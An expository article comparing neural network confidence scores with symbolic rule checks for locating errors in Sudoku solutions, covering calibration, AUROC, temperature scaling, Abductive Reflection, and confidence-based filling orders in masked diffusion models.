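# Can a neural network's confidence scores locate its errors? A comparison with checks against symbolic rules

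## Confidence scores, symbolic rules and what it means to locate an error

Error localization means identifying which parts of an output are wrong, rather than only detecting that it contains a mistake. The task arises in structured prediction, a branch of machine learning in which a program produces outputs made of many linked elements, such as the words of a translation, the labels of objects in a photograph or the tokens (words and fragments of words) of a piece of code. The program is now usually a neural network, which learns from examples and assigns a probability to each element it predicts. One way to look for errors is to use these probabilities, and another is to check the output against explicit rules that every correct output obeys.

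Sudoku is a convenient test case because both the right answer and the rules are known exactly. The grid has 81 cells in nine rows, nine columns and nine 3×3 boxes. Some cells contain printed digits, called clues, and the player fills in the rest so that each digit from 1 to 9 appears once in every row, column and box. A proper puzzle has exactly one solution. *Efficient Rectification of Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Inconsistencies by Abductive Reflection* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) treats the completed grid as a structured prediction of 81 symbols, which a network produces all at once. The cells depend on one another, since a 7 in one cell excludes a 7 from 20 others. Even a network that filled each of 50 blank cells correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get about two grids in five wrong.

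### From raw scores to confidence

For each cell the network computes nine raw scores, one per digit, which researchers call logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the nine logits z₁ to z₉ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₉))

Suppose that for some blank cell the digit 4 has a logit of 3, the 7 has 2, the 1 has 1, and the other six digits have −1 each. The exponentials are 20.09, 7.39, 2.72 and six times 0.37, which add up to 32.40. The 4 therefore gets a probability of 0.62, the 7 gets 0.23, the 1 gets 0.08 and each of the others gets about 0.01, so the network writes a 4.

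A confidence score condenses these nine numbers into one. Four are in common use:

- The **highest probability**, max pₖ, is 0.62 for this cell.
- The **probability margin** is the highest probability minus the second highest, here 0.62 − 0.23 = 0.39.
- The **entropy**, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, measures how widely the probability is spread. It is 0 when one digit has all of it and ln 9, about 2.20, when all nine digits are equally likely. This cell has 1.15. High entropy means low confidence.
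- The **probability of the element present** is the pₖ of whichever digit currently stands in the cell. That is 0.62 if the cell holds the 4, but 0.23 if it holds a 7.

The highest probability and the margin can order the same cells differently. A cell split 0.50 to 0.45 between two digits, for example, has a margin of only 0.05 even though its highest probability is 0.50. The probability of the element present differs from the highest probability only when the network gives another digit a higher probability than the one in the cell, which happens when a network processes a finished output again. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability of the element present for masked diffusion models, which start from blanks, fill them in over several steps and can turn a doubtful token back into a blank.

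### Calibration, ranking and localization

People ask three different things of a confidence score, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the others.

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often its predictions are correct. Of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, and the error is the average difference between a bin's mean confidence and its share of correct predictions, weighted by bin size. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, the paper by Guo and colleagues, reports calibration errors of typically 4 to 10 percentage points in the image and text classifiers of the time.

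Ranking concerns whether the wrong elements have lower scores than the right ones. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect prediction are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. The AUROC is how often the bet wins. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means that every correct prediction has higher confidence than every incorrect one.

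To locate errors, a user flags a fixed share of the elements, usually those with the lowest scores, and checks how many of the errors are among them. Two scores with the same AUROC can catch different numbers of errors when 20% of the elements are flagged, because the AUROC averages over every possible cut-off and the user has to pick one.

An example with ten cells, seven right and three wrong, is enough to show how calibration differs from ranking. We compare three ways of scoring the cells, breaking ties at random.

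| Score | Values on the ten cells | Calibration error | AUROC | Errors among the three lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.7 on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.9 on average |
| Two-level | 0.8 on five cells, one of them wrong; 0.6 on five cells, two of them wrong | 0 | 0.62 | 1.2 on average |
| Overconfident | 0.99 on the seven right cells, 0.95 on the three wrong ones | 0.28 | 1.00 | 3 |

The flat score is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. The two-level score is also perfectly calibrated, but one error is among the cells with the higher score. The overconfident score averages 0.98 when only 70% of the cells are right, yet flagging its three lowest values finds all three errors. *Beyond ECE* (2026) gives the general version of the flat case, in which assigning the average accuracy to every prediction as its confidence brings the calibration error to zero for any number of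 bins. Kubaty, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* that a threshold on a constant score leads to the same decision for every input.

### Why temperature scaling mends one and not the other

The most popular repair for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax. Practitioners choose the T that makes the probabilities best fit the correct answers on a separate set of labelled examples. With T = 2, the top probability in the worked cell drops from 0.62 to 0.36. The 4 still has the highest probability, since dividing by a positive number keeps the logits in order. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that a higher temperature always raises the entropy of such a prediction, unless all the digits are already equally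 likely. Adjusting this one parameter is often enough to correct the calibration. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, it cut the calibration error of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

Temperature scaling can change how cells rank by confidence when there are more than two possible answers. With only two, the highest probability depends only on the gap between the two logits, so dividing every gap by the same T doesn't change the cells' order. With nine digits, it also depends on the logits of the other rivals. For example, suppose cell A has one rival digit 0.5 below the top logit and seven that are 10 below, while cell B has all eight rivals 2.7 below. At T = 1, the highest probabilities are 0.62 for A and 0.65 for B, so A is more suspect. At T = 2, they are 0.55 and 0.33, so B is more suspect, because the higher temperature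 raises the probabilities of all eight of its rivals.

Such swaps tend to be few and to have little effect overall. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compared three networks on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling improved calibration in all of them but left their distance from an ideal ranking, in which every correct prediction comes before every wrong one, almost unchanged. Methods that bring in new information did better, especially averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks. *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of networks that process medical images, reports results for temperature scaling and three related methods. Across six tests, rescaling cut the calibration error by 54 to 77% but changed the AUROC by only about 0.001.

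A high enough temperature does lower the AUROC noticeably. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) found that a temperature of about 15 lowered it from 0.841 to 0.789, averaged over ten training runs, and that at still higher temperatures it levelled off near 0.784. This levelling off follows from the formula, because as T grows, the order of the cells approaches the order of the gap between the top logit and the average logit, and then stops changing. Methods that calibrate a network during training can lower the AUROC more. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested label smoothing, which trains a network towards targets slightly short of certainty. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, it lowered the AUROC of a 110-layer network from 0.908 to 0.819. Good calibration alone is therefore not evidence that a model's low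 scores point to its errors.

### Measuring whether the flags land on errors

Recall is the share of errors that get flagged, and precision is the share of flagged elements that are errors. For example, a completed 81-cell grid might have eight wrong digits, and someone might flag the 16 cells with the lowest confidence, about 20% of the grid. If six of the eight errors are among those cells, recall is 75% and precision is 6 out of 16, or 37.5%. Precision could not exceed 50% here, because 16 cells were flagged and only eight were wrong.

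These figures mean little unless they are compared with random flagging. Randomly flagging 20% of the cells catches 20% of the errors on average, however many errors there are, and the expected precision equals the overall error rate, which is just under 10% in this grid. Flagging more cells raises recall even when the score carries no information, so a comparison between two methods is fair only if both flag the same share of cells.

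Hit@K is a less strict measure of how often at least one true error is among the K elements with the lowest confidence. Its chance level rises with the number of errors. Five cells picked at random from 81 include a lone error 6% of the time, but include at least one of eight errors 41% of the time. A Hit@5 of 50% would therefore be far above chance with one error but close to chance with eight.

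A model can show a large average confidence gap between correct and altered tokens and still do poorly on Hit@K. Zhang and colleagues altered one token in each of a set of working programs and ran several language models on the results. One model, Dream-7B-Base, gave the intact tokens a confidence 0.58 higher, on average, than the altered ones, but the altered token had the lowest confidence in the program in only about 9% of cases. Two models with much smaller average gaps did better. A program has many correct tokens, and a single one with an unusually low score is enough to keep the error from ranking lowest.

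### Rules, violations and solvers

A knowledge base is the set of explicit rules an output must satisfy, written in a form that a program can check. Hu and colleagues write theirs for Sudoku in propositional logic, a language of true-or-false statements joined by "and", "or" and "not". One way to do this uses 729 basic statements, each of the form "the cell in row r and column c holds the digit d". Some rules require every cell to hold a digit, and the others forbid two cells in the same row, column or box from holding the same digit. There are 810 such pairs of cells and nine digits, which makes 7,290 prohibitions.

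A rule violation is a set of elements that cannot all be right, because together they break a rule. If a network writes a 7 in both the first and sixth cells of the top row, at least one 7 is wrong, even if the network gave each a probability of 0.99. The violation does not show which 7 is wrong unless one of them is a printed clue, in which case the other must be wrong.

A single wrong digit usually clashes with several correct cells. If the rest of the grid is correct, the wrong digit clashes with the same digit in its row, with another copy in its column, and sometimes with a third in its box. Flagging every cell involved in a clash therefore marks three or four cells for one error, which gives perfect recall but a precision of between 25 and 33%. The rules do always detect that a completed grid is wrong if it keeps the clues of a proper puzzle, because the only such grid that breaks no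 rule is the solution.

A solver is a program that fills in missing elements so that all the rules hold, or reports that it can't find a way to do so. A typical Sudoku solver fills in the digits that the rules force. Where the rules leave a choice, it tries a digit, works out the consequences, and backtracks if it reaches a contradiction. It can also detect conflicts that comparing pairs of cells would miss, because a partly filled grid can have no duplicates and still be impossible to complete.

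To repair a network's output, one blanks the flagged cells, keeps the others and gives the grid to the solver. If a correct digit is flagged by mistake, the solver restores it after some extra search. But if a wrong digit is left in the grid, the puzzle becomes unsolvable, because the clues of a proper Sudoku allow only one completion and that digit is not part of it. Hu and colleagues describe this outcome as the solver crashing. Recall therefore matters far more than precision for this kind of repair, and many grids can still fail when recall is 90%.

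Researchers disagree about how to flag a network's errors. Hu and colleagues argue from a Sudoku experiment at Nanjing University that low confidence misses errors that rules expose, because a network trained only on correct answers never has to learn the rules behind them. The opposing view is that the probabilities contain the needed information, but much depends on how they are read, for instance by using the margin between the two highest probabilities instead of the highest alone. A third approach uses the rules to find the cells in conflict and the confidence scores to choose among them.

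## The case that confidence misses errors which rules expose

Hu and colleagues argue from how a network is trained to solve Sudoku. Ordinary training uses puzzles and their solutions, and adjusts the network to give the correct digits high probabilities. The solutions all obey the rules of Sudoku, but the training doesn't include those rules or check answers against them. The network can learn any pattern that helps to predict digits, including patterns that hold only by accident in the training set, and its confidence in a cell depends on those patterns. It can therefore be confident in a cell that breaks a rule, or unsure of one that doesn't. Whether training on correct answers alone must have this effect is a theoretical question. Hu and colleagues' main evidence is an experiment in which a second output, trained on the rules, found many more errors than confidence did.

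Hu and colleagues won an Outstanding Paper Award at AAAI 2025, a large general conference on artificial intelligence, for their method, Abductive Reflection. It builds on abductive learning, in which a network turns raw data into symbols and a reasoning program revises the symbols to fit a knowledge base. Abduction means reasoning from observations to a possible explanation. In Sudoku, the observations are the digits the program keeps, and the explanation is a way to fill the other cells without breaking the rules.

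Earlier versions of abductive learning searched for the cells to revise by blanking one set, using the solver to check whether a valid grid was still possible, and trying another set if it was not. An 81-cell grid has 2⁸¹ such sets, about 2.4 × 10²⁴. According to Hu and colleagues, the search usually limited the framework to outputs of fewer than ten elements. Abductive Reflection replaces the search by having the network predict the locations of the errors in one step.

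### How the reflection vector works

The network has a shared body and two output layers. For puzzles with printed digits, the body is a graph neural network, in which cells pass information to one another. After eight rounds of this, the body has produced 128 numbers for each cell. The answer layer turns these into logits, one per digit, and picks the digit with the highest logit. The reflection layer uses the same 128 numbers to mark the cell as keep or redo. The 81 marks make up the reflection vector, which the network outputs at the same time as the answer.

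The program then blanks every cell marked "redo", keeps the rest, and passes the grid to MiniSAT, an open-source solver for propositional logic. It calls the solver only once per puzzle, however large the output is.

Hu and colleagues train the reflection layer by scoring each grid against the rules, without telling the layer which cells are wrong. A grid earns one point for every row, column and box without a duplicate, and ten more if it breaks no rule, for a maximum of 37. The reward is the score after blanking minus the score before.

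Suppose a completed grid has one wrong digit, which also appears elsewhere in its row, its column and its box, so the grid scores 24 points. Blanking the wrong cell raises the score to 37, a reward of 13. Blanking a correct cell not involved in the clash adds nothing, and blanking the correct copy in the same row adds only one or two points.

The reward changes in whole points, so training can't follow a smooth slope towards better marks, as it does for the answer layer. Hu and colleagues therefore use REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for learning from rewards. When a pattern of marks earns a reward, the algorithm makes that pattern more probable, in proportion to the size of the reward. It does so by moving the network's weights θ in the direction

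ΔCon · ∇θ log fθ(ŷ, r | x)

where ΔCon is the reward and fθ(ŷ, r | x) is the probability that the network gives to the answer ŷ and the reflection vector r for the puzzle x. Both output layers draw on the same body, so the rules also shape the features behind the answers.

This reward alone would make the network mark too much. An empty cell duplicates nothing, so blanking can never create a clash, and a network that marked the whole grid would earn the full 37 points and leave all the work to the solver. A second loss discourages this:

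L = max(0, C − k)²

Here k is the average share of cells that the network keeps, and C is a number between 0 and 1 that the experimenters choose. In their main experiments C is 0.8, so the loss is zero if the network keeps at least 80% of the cells, 0.01 if it keeps 70%, and 0.64 if it keeps none.

Training minimizes the equally weighted sum of these two losses and the ordinary loss for the answer layer. Only the ordinary loss needs the solutions to the puzzles, so the reflection layer can also learn from puzzles whose solutions are not given. Hu and colleagues tested this with 20,000 training puzzles in printed digits. With solutions to all of them, Abductive Reflection solved 97.4% of 1,000 test puzzles. With solutions to only 2,000, it solved 94.7%. Three published methods that used all 20,000 solutions solved between 73.1% and 76.5%, and the same graph neural network without repair solved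 55.6%. The rules clearly added something that the solutions had not, but much of the gain comes from the solver, which the three published methods did not use.

Printed puzzles are a poor test of error localization, however, because the solver MiniSAT solved all 1,000 without help. Abductive Reflection only reduced its time on the test set from 0.227 seconds to 0.217. With a slower solver written in Prolog, it reduced the time from 106 seconds to 32. Using Abductive Reflection on printed puzzles therefore trades 2.6 percentage points of accuracy for speed.

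### The comparison on visual Sudoku

Visual Sudoku replaces printed digits with pictures of handwritten ones, which a solver can't read. Hu and colleagues used the boards from *SATNet* (2019), which proposed a network layer that learns logical rules from examples. There are 9,000 boards for training and 1,000 for testing, with an average of 36.2 clues each. The input is 81 pictures from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 stands for an empty cell, as *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2023) explains.

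A single misread clue can make a puzzle unsolvable. *SATNet* calculates that a digit reader with 99.2% accuracy would read every clue correctly on only 74.7% of boards (0.992 to the power of 36.2, the average number of clues). Hu and colleagues combined a reader with 99.6% accuracy with a solver and got 67.8% of boards right. By the same calculation, their reader would get all the clues right on 86% of boards and all 81 pictures right on 72%. The actual result is much closer to 72%, which suggests that misread zeros, which mark empty cells, caused some of the failures by adding false clues.

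Hu and colleagues then compared four ways of choosing which cells to blank, using the same network, rules and solver for each. The confidence method keeps the 80% of cells with the highest confidence and blanks the rest, about 16 per board. Cornelio, Stuehmer and colleagues introduced the second method, NASR (Neural Attention for Symbolic Reasoning), in *Learning Where and When to Reason in Neuro-Symbolic Inference*. It uses a separate network to pick the cells. The other two methods are the reflection vector and the older search.

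| Method | Errors caught (recall) | Boards solved | Time for the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, 80% of cells kept | 82.64% | 64.3% | 0.24 s |
| NASR | 95.86% | 82.7% | 0.26 s |
| Reflection vector, C = 0.8 | 99.04% | 93.5% | 0.22 s |
| Search over sets of cells | no result | no result | over an hour |

The search can require more than a billion queries to the solver for one board. Among the methods that finished, confidence missed 17.4% of the errors and the reflection vector missed just under 1%. The share of boards solved varied between the five runs by about 6 percentage points for confidence and 3 for the reflection vector, much less than the 29-point gap between the two methods. Abductive Reflection solved 93.5% of boards when the digit reader was trained in advance on unlabelled pictures, but 77.8% when Hu and colleagues trained everything together from scratch.

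They also varied the share of the grid that each method keeps. For the reflection vector, they set C to that share.

| Share kept | Errors caught by confidence | Boards solved with confidence | Errors caught by the reflection vector | Boards solved with the reflection vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 93.18% | 77.2% | 99.31% | 95.8% |
| 70% | 88.60% | 70.1% | 99.25% | 94.5% |
| 80% | 82.64% | 64.3% | 99.04% | 93.5% |
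| 90% | 71.05% | 52.1% | 98.86% | 91.2% |

The first row is the best evidence for their position. Even when the confidence method blanked 40% of the grid, it missed 6.8% of the errors. Those wrong digits were among the 60% of cells in which the network was most confident, so no reasonable cut-off would have found them. The reflection vector missed only 1.1% of the errors at its strictest setting.

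Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with one puzzle that uses printed digits. The network got the cell in the third row and third column wrong, but the confidence method flagged the cell in the first row and first column, which was correct. Some solutions in the dataset have a 4 in the first of these cells and a 7 in the second. Hu and colleagues suggest that the network learned to associate the two digits, so an error in one cell lowered its confidence in the other. The reflection vector mostly marked cells that duplicated a digit in their row, column or box.

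The example is weaker than it looks because the rules do connect the two cells. Both lie in the top-left box, so they can't hold the same digit, and doubt about one can reasonably spread to the other. If all digits were interchangeable, one solution in 72 would contain this pair of digits by chance, or about 280 in a training set of 20,000. Hu and colleagues don't report whether the pair is more common than that, so the accidental pattern could explain the lost confidence, but this hasn't been demonstrated.

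### How missed errors add up over a board

The method with 83% recall solves only 64% of boards because the solver needs every wrong digit removed. If a board has n errors and a method catches each one independently with probability r, it catches all of them with probability rⁿ.

| Errors on the board | Confidence (r = 0.8264) | NASR (r = 0.9586) | Reflection vector (r = 0.9904) |
|---|---|---|---|
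| 1 | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| 2 | 68% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 39% | 81% | 95% |
| 9 | 18% | 68% | 92% |

When a board has five errors, confidence scores locate all of them 39% of the time and the reflection vector does so 95% of the time. The share of repairable boards therefore differs by 56 percentage points, although recall differs by only 16.

No single number of errors per board fits the results. Solving 64.3% of boards with confidence would imply about 2.3 errors on each, while solving 93.5% with the reflection vector would imply about 7. This is probably because errors cluster. One misread clue can lead the network to fill several other cells wrongly, while many boards have no errors.

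The sweep gives a rough idea of how many boards are free of errors. Such a board is almost always solved after the repair, because the solver restores any correct digits that the method blanks. The confidence method solved 52.1% of boards when it kept 90% of the cells, so at most about half of the boards were free of errors. Suppose exactly half were, and the other half had nine errors each. The formula then predicts that confidence solves 52%, 59%, 67% and 76% of boards as the share kept drops from 90% to 60%. The actual figures were 52.1%, 64.3%, 70.1% and 77.2%. The formula also predicts 84% for NASR and 96% for the reflection vector at C = 0.8, where the actual figures were 82.7% and 93.5%. All six predictions are within the variation between runs.

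Hu and colleagues don't report the number of errors per board, so the figures of one half and nine are guesses that happen to fit. But these guesses show that the confidence score could find most errors even though few boards were solved, since a method needs a recall of 92.6% to solve even half of the boards with nine errors.

### Whether the comparison is fair to confidence

Confidence located errors far better than chance in this experiment. Flagging 20% of the cells by confidence caught four times as many errors as flagging at random, and flagging 10% caught 71% of the errors, seven times the chance level. Confidence still beat chance when the share flagged rose from 30% to 40%. The extra cells contained 4.6% of all errors, while a random choice among the cells not yet flagged would have found 1.6%. Drawing straight lines between the four points of the sweep gives an AUROC of about 0.87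 to 0.89, depending on how many cells were wrong. Hu and colleagues write that it is challenging to establish a correlation between confidence and inconsistency with the rules. In their own results, confidence correlates strongly with errors, but not strongly enough for a repair that fails if a single error remains.

It is also unclear whether the two methods flagged the same number of cells. The confidence method blanks a fixed share, but C is only a soft limit, as Hu and colleagues point out, so a network trained with C = 0.8 doesn't have to keep 80% of the cells. Keeping 70% incurs a penalty of 0.01, while removing a single wrong digit can gain 13 points, although the two numbers enter the training in different ways and aren't directly comparable. Hu and colleagues don't report the share the network kept. But a difference in flagged share probably can't explain the whole gap. Even if the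 reflection vector flagged 40% of the grid at C = 0.8, confidence missed seven times as many errors when it flagged that share.

They also leave out precision, so the reflection vector may have flagged many correct cells along with the wrong ones. The reward does little to discourage this. In the example with one wrong digit, blanking the correct copies in its row, column and box removes every duplicate, just as blanking the wrong digit does, and so earns all 27 points for rows, columns and boxes. Whether it also earns the ten-point bonus depends on how the program checks the board. If the program only checks for duplicates, the two choices earn the same reward, although one leaves the wrong digit in place and makes the puzzle unsolvable. Blanking all the cells in the clash is the safe choice, and C = 0.8 allows about 16 blanks. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* (2026), a later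 paper on the same framework, describes Abductive Reflection as learning to locate inconsistent predictions, which can include correct digits.

This hardly matters for Sudoku, because the solver restores the correct digits, but it would matter to a person who had to check each flagged cell by hand. If 5.6% of cells were wrong, as the guess above implies, even a method that caught every error by flagging 20% of the grid would have a precision of only 28%.

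Another difficulty is that confidence plus a solver solved slightly fewer boards than the digit reader plus a solver, 64.3% against 67.8%. The difference is within the variation between runs, but one would expect a network that also fills in the empty cells to help. The extra digits it passes to the solver are probably the reason it didn't. The digit reader passes on about 36 clues, while the confidence method keeps 65 cells, so on an average board at least 29 of them are the network's own answers for empty cells. The solver could have worked these out from the clues, and each one could add an error. When the method kept only 60% of the cells, it solved 77.2% of boards, more than the digit reader. The share of boards solved therefore depends on how many unnecessary digits a method keeps as well as on how well it finds errors.

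Finally, the confidence method is simple. It applies one cut-off to a single score from the unmodified network. Hu and colleagues didn't try the probability margin or the entropy, or average the scores of several networks. Their result shows that this score misses errors that another method finds, but it doesn't show how many of those errors a better use of the same probabilities would catch.

### Where the advantage comes from

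The reflection vector is the output of a neural network. It doesn't check the rules when it marks a board, so it can miss a violation that a simple search for duplicates would catch. Training uses the rules in its reward, and the solver uses them again to fill in the blanks. The experiment therefore compares two neural outputs, one trained on solutions and the other on rules. None of the four methods explicitly checked the rules and flagged every clashing cell.

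This advantage has more than one possible explanation. The reflection layer may have learned something from the rules that it couldn't learn from solutions. It may also do better because it is designed only to find errors, while a confidence score is a by-product of choosing digits. NASR's separate network is also designed only to find errors. According to Hu and colleagues, this network uses only the first network's output labels and is trained in advance on a large set of artificial examples. It still closed about four-fifths of the gap in recall between confidence and the reflection vector. Training a reflection layer of the same design on known right and wrong cells instead of on rules could separate the two explanations, but Hu and colleagues report no such test.

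An experiment in *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (November 2026) comes close to this case. Oh, Kim and colleagues took a masked diffusion model with eight billion parameters, trained it on worked solutions to Sudoku puzzles, and tested it on 190 puzzles with a 4×4 grid. They fitted a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it uses to compute its probabilities. The probe separated wrong cells from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.838, against 0.685 for confidence. When the model first chose a digit, the figures were 0.866 and 0.732. The probe also ranked wrong cells above correct ones within the same puzzle, so it did more than recognize difficult puzzles.

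This supports Hu and colleagues' main point, because confidence again left out information about errors that could be recovered from the same network by another method. It also fits their choice to connect the reflection layer directly to the network's body. But it counts against their explanation. The probe learned from examples of right and wrong cells and had no access to the rules, so the hidden states of a model trained on solutions already contained the information. At least part of the problem, then, is that a cell's highest probability poorly summarizes what the network has computed.

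The same experiment shows why it matters that a solver fills the blanks. Oh and colleagues took 77 puzzles that the model had failed, blanked only the incorrect cells in its answers and let the model fill them in again. It solved only six. The rest of its text, including the reasoning that had led to the error, was still in place, and the model usually chose the same wrong digit. A solver would have completed all 77, because the remaining digits were correct and each puzzle had only one solution. The high share of boards that Hu and colleagues solved therefore depends on the solver as much as on finding the errors.

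However, when a network reads the clues from pictures, a grid can satisfy every rule and still be wrong, because a misread clue may belong to a different, equally valid puzzle. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) presents a network layer whose outputs are certain to satisfy the rules. This method got 66% of Sudoku boards right, compared with 25% for the strongest comparable method without such a guarantee, but the remaining third satisfied the rules and were still wrong. A reward that counts only violations can't teach a network to find errors of this kind.

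A solver can also use confidence scores without flagging individual cells. *Scalable Coupling of Deep Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2023) describes a method that turns the digit reader's logits into penalties. If a clue's logit is 3 for the digit 4 and 2 for the digit 7, the penalty for reading it as a 7 is one unit higher. The solver then searches for the complete grid with the lowest total penalty, and it changes the reading of a clue when a slightly less likely digit makes the puzzle solvable. It can consider the uncertainty in all the clues together, whereas using a cut-off means making a separate and final decision about each cell.

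On the same *SATNet* boards, this method solved 94.1%, about the same as the reflection vector's 93.5%, even though it had to learn the rules of Sudoku from examples. But it attached these costs only to cells with a clue, which gave it the advantage of not having to recognize empty cells from pictures of zeros. On a harder set of 1,000 boards with 17 clues each, it solved 760, and in 87 of those the solver had corrected at least one misread digit.

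Other methods have since done better on visual Sudoku. AbdAlmageed (2026), in *AS2*, trained a network directly on a smooth version of the rules. It filled in 99.89% of cells correctly on 1,000 test boards. A simple procedure that chose the digits one at a time then made every board satisfy the rules, without a solver. The previous best result AbdAlmageed cites came from a method that passed a digit reader's calibrated probabilities to a solver and solved 99.4% of boards.

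## The case that confidence is informative when read well

Misclassification detection is the task of telling a classifier's wrong answers from its right ones. The classifier's highest class probability has done well at this for years. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2017), Hendrycks and Gimpel found that this probability tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones, and proposed it as the baseline for later methods. Many more elaborate scores followed, but when Jaeger and colleagues compared a range of them in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (2023), the baseline performed best overall. Rabanser and Papernot's averaged networks and Oh and colleagues' probe have since outperformed it.

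An image classifier, however, gives each picture one label, and no rule connects the labels of different pictures. Masked diffusion models that solve Sudoku provide more relevant evidence. They are not given the rules, and they can use their own confidence to choose which cell to fill next, so the share of puzzles they solve depends on how informative that confidence is.

### How a masked diffusion model fills a grid

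For training, the experimenters take a solved grid, blank a random set of cells and adjust the network to give the missing digits high probabilities. Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, write the quantity to be minimized as

L = −E[ (1/λ) · Σ log pθ(xᵢ | visible cells) ]

where the sum runs over the blanked cells and xᵢ is the correct digit for cell i. The number λ is the chance of blanking each cell, drawn afresh between 0 and 1 for every grid. Dividing by λ makes up for the smaller number of cells to predict when few are blank. Nothing in the formula refers to rows, columns or boxes.

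To solve a puzzle, the program starts from the clues and repeats three steps:

1. The network computes nine probabilities for every blank cell.
2. An ordering rule picks the cell to fill, or several at once.
3. The program writes a digit there, typically the most probable one, and leaves it in place.

The network then recomputes its probabilities with the new digit visible. A correct digit makes the neighbouring cells easier to predict, while a wrong one gives the network false information about them.

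With a perfect network, the order of filling cells would not matter, because every blank cell in a proper puzzle has one correct digit and the network would give it a probability of 1. Some cells are much easier for real networks than others. If eight digits of a row are in place, the ninth follows directly, but other cells depend on long chains of deduction. A good ordering rule fills the easy cells first and the others once more of the grid is known.

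### What the filling order reveals

In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) compared three ordering rules on one trained network with six million parameters. They trained it on puzzles that can be solved with seven fixed strategies and no guessing. The harder test puzzles need other strategies or trial and error.

| Ordering rule | Puzzles solved | Harder puzzles solved |
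|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.88% | 3.62% |
| Highest probability first | 18.51% | 9.44% |
| Largest margin first | 89.49% | 49.88% |

They also trained a network seven times as large to write the digits one after another, and showed it a suitable order for each training puzzle. The larger network solved 87.18% of the ordinary puzzles and 32.57% of the harder ones. The smaller network did better using an order derived only from its own probabilities.

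The three rows come from the same network, so the order accounts for the whole difference between them. Suppose a puzzle has 50 blank cells and each fill is correct independently with the same probability. Solving 6.88% of puzzles would then mean getting about one fill in 19 wrong, and solving 89.49% would mean about one in 450. Real errors are not independent, since one wrong digit leads to others, but the calculation gives an idea of how well the margin separates safe cells from unsafe ones.

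### Whether the margin is the better score

Kim and colleagues argue that the highest probability is misleading when two digits are almost equally likely in a cell, which is common in Sudoku. Suppose that cell A has a probability of 0.50 for 4 and 0.49 for 7, while cell B has 0.45 for 2 and 0.069 for each of the other eight digits. Cell A ranks first by highest probability, but cell B ranks first by margin, the difference between the top two probabilities, which is 0.38 for B and 0.01 for A.

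One reason to wait before filling cell A is that its neighbours seem to rule out all but two digits, so one more digit in its row, column or box could settle it. Filling it now would require an almost random choice between the two, and a wrong choice would cause errors in the cells that depend on it.

But if the probabilities are calibrated, the 4 in cell A is correct 50% of the time and the 2 in cell B only 45% of the time, so choosing by margin picks the cell that is more likely to be wrong. The margin can still be the better rule if A gains more than B from waiting, or if the network's probabilities are unreliable in near-ties. Experiments are needed to tell whether either is true.

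Mohamud, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion*, repeated the comparison on the same dataset and traced most of the gap to random noise that Kim and colleagues had added to each cell's score before choosing the cells to fill. Without the noise, the two rules perform almost equally.

| Ordering rule | Solved without noise | Solved with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability first | 92.63% | 18.71% |
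| Largest margin first | 92.18% | 91.53% |
| Learned order | 93.79% | 93.75% |

The margin's wider range explains part of the difference. If two digits share all the probability, as p and 1 − p, the highest probability is p and the margin is 2p − 1. A certain cell and an evenly split one therefore differ by 0.5 in highest probability and by 1 in margin, so the same noise reverses their order less often when they are ranked by margin. Kim and colleagues used Gumbel noise, a standard way to randomize a ranking, with a coefficient of 0.5. Adding this noise directly to the scores would rank the split cell above the certain one 27% of the time by highest probability and 12% of the time by margin. A 12% rate would still ruin many grids, so the wider range can't be the full explanation.

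The 71-point gap that Kim and colleagues found therefore mostly measures how well each score withstands noise, so it is no reason to expect that Hu and colleagues would have found many more errors with the margin. The near-tie without noise doesn't rule that out, though, because filling and flagging use opposite ends of the ranking. A cell whose highest probability is 0.99 must have a margin between 0.98 and 0.99, so the two scores are nearly equal for the safest cells. But if the highest probability is 0.50, the margin can be anything from 0 to 0.44. A flagging method has to rank doubtful cells like these, and the filling experiments provide little information about them.

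### Confidence against human and solver orders

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found no advantage for the margin in *Scheduling Thoughts*. They trained a masked diffusion model with about a billion parameters on a million puzzles, and compared the model's own orders for filling in cells with one based on how human experts solve Sudoku.

| Order | Puzzles solved | Cells correct |
|---|---|---|
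| Random | 62.7% | 89.80% |
| Human expert | 76.6% | 96.18% |
| Largest margin first | 80.0% | 98.38% |
| Lowest entropy first | 81.0% | 98.53% |
| Highest probability first | 82.0% | 98.56% |
| Learned order | 91.8% | 99.21% |

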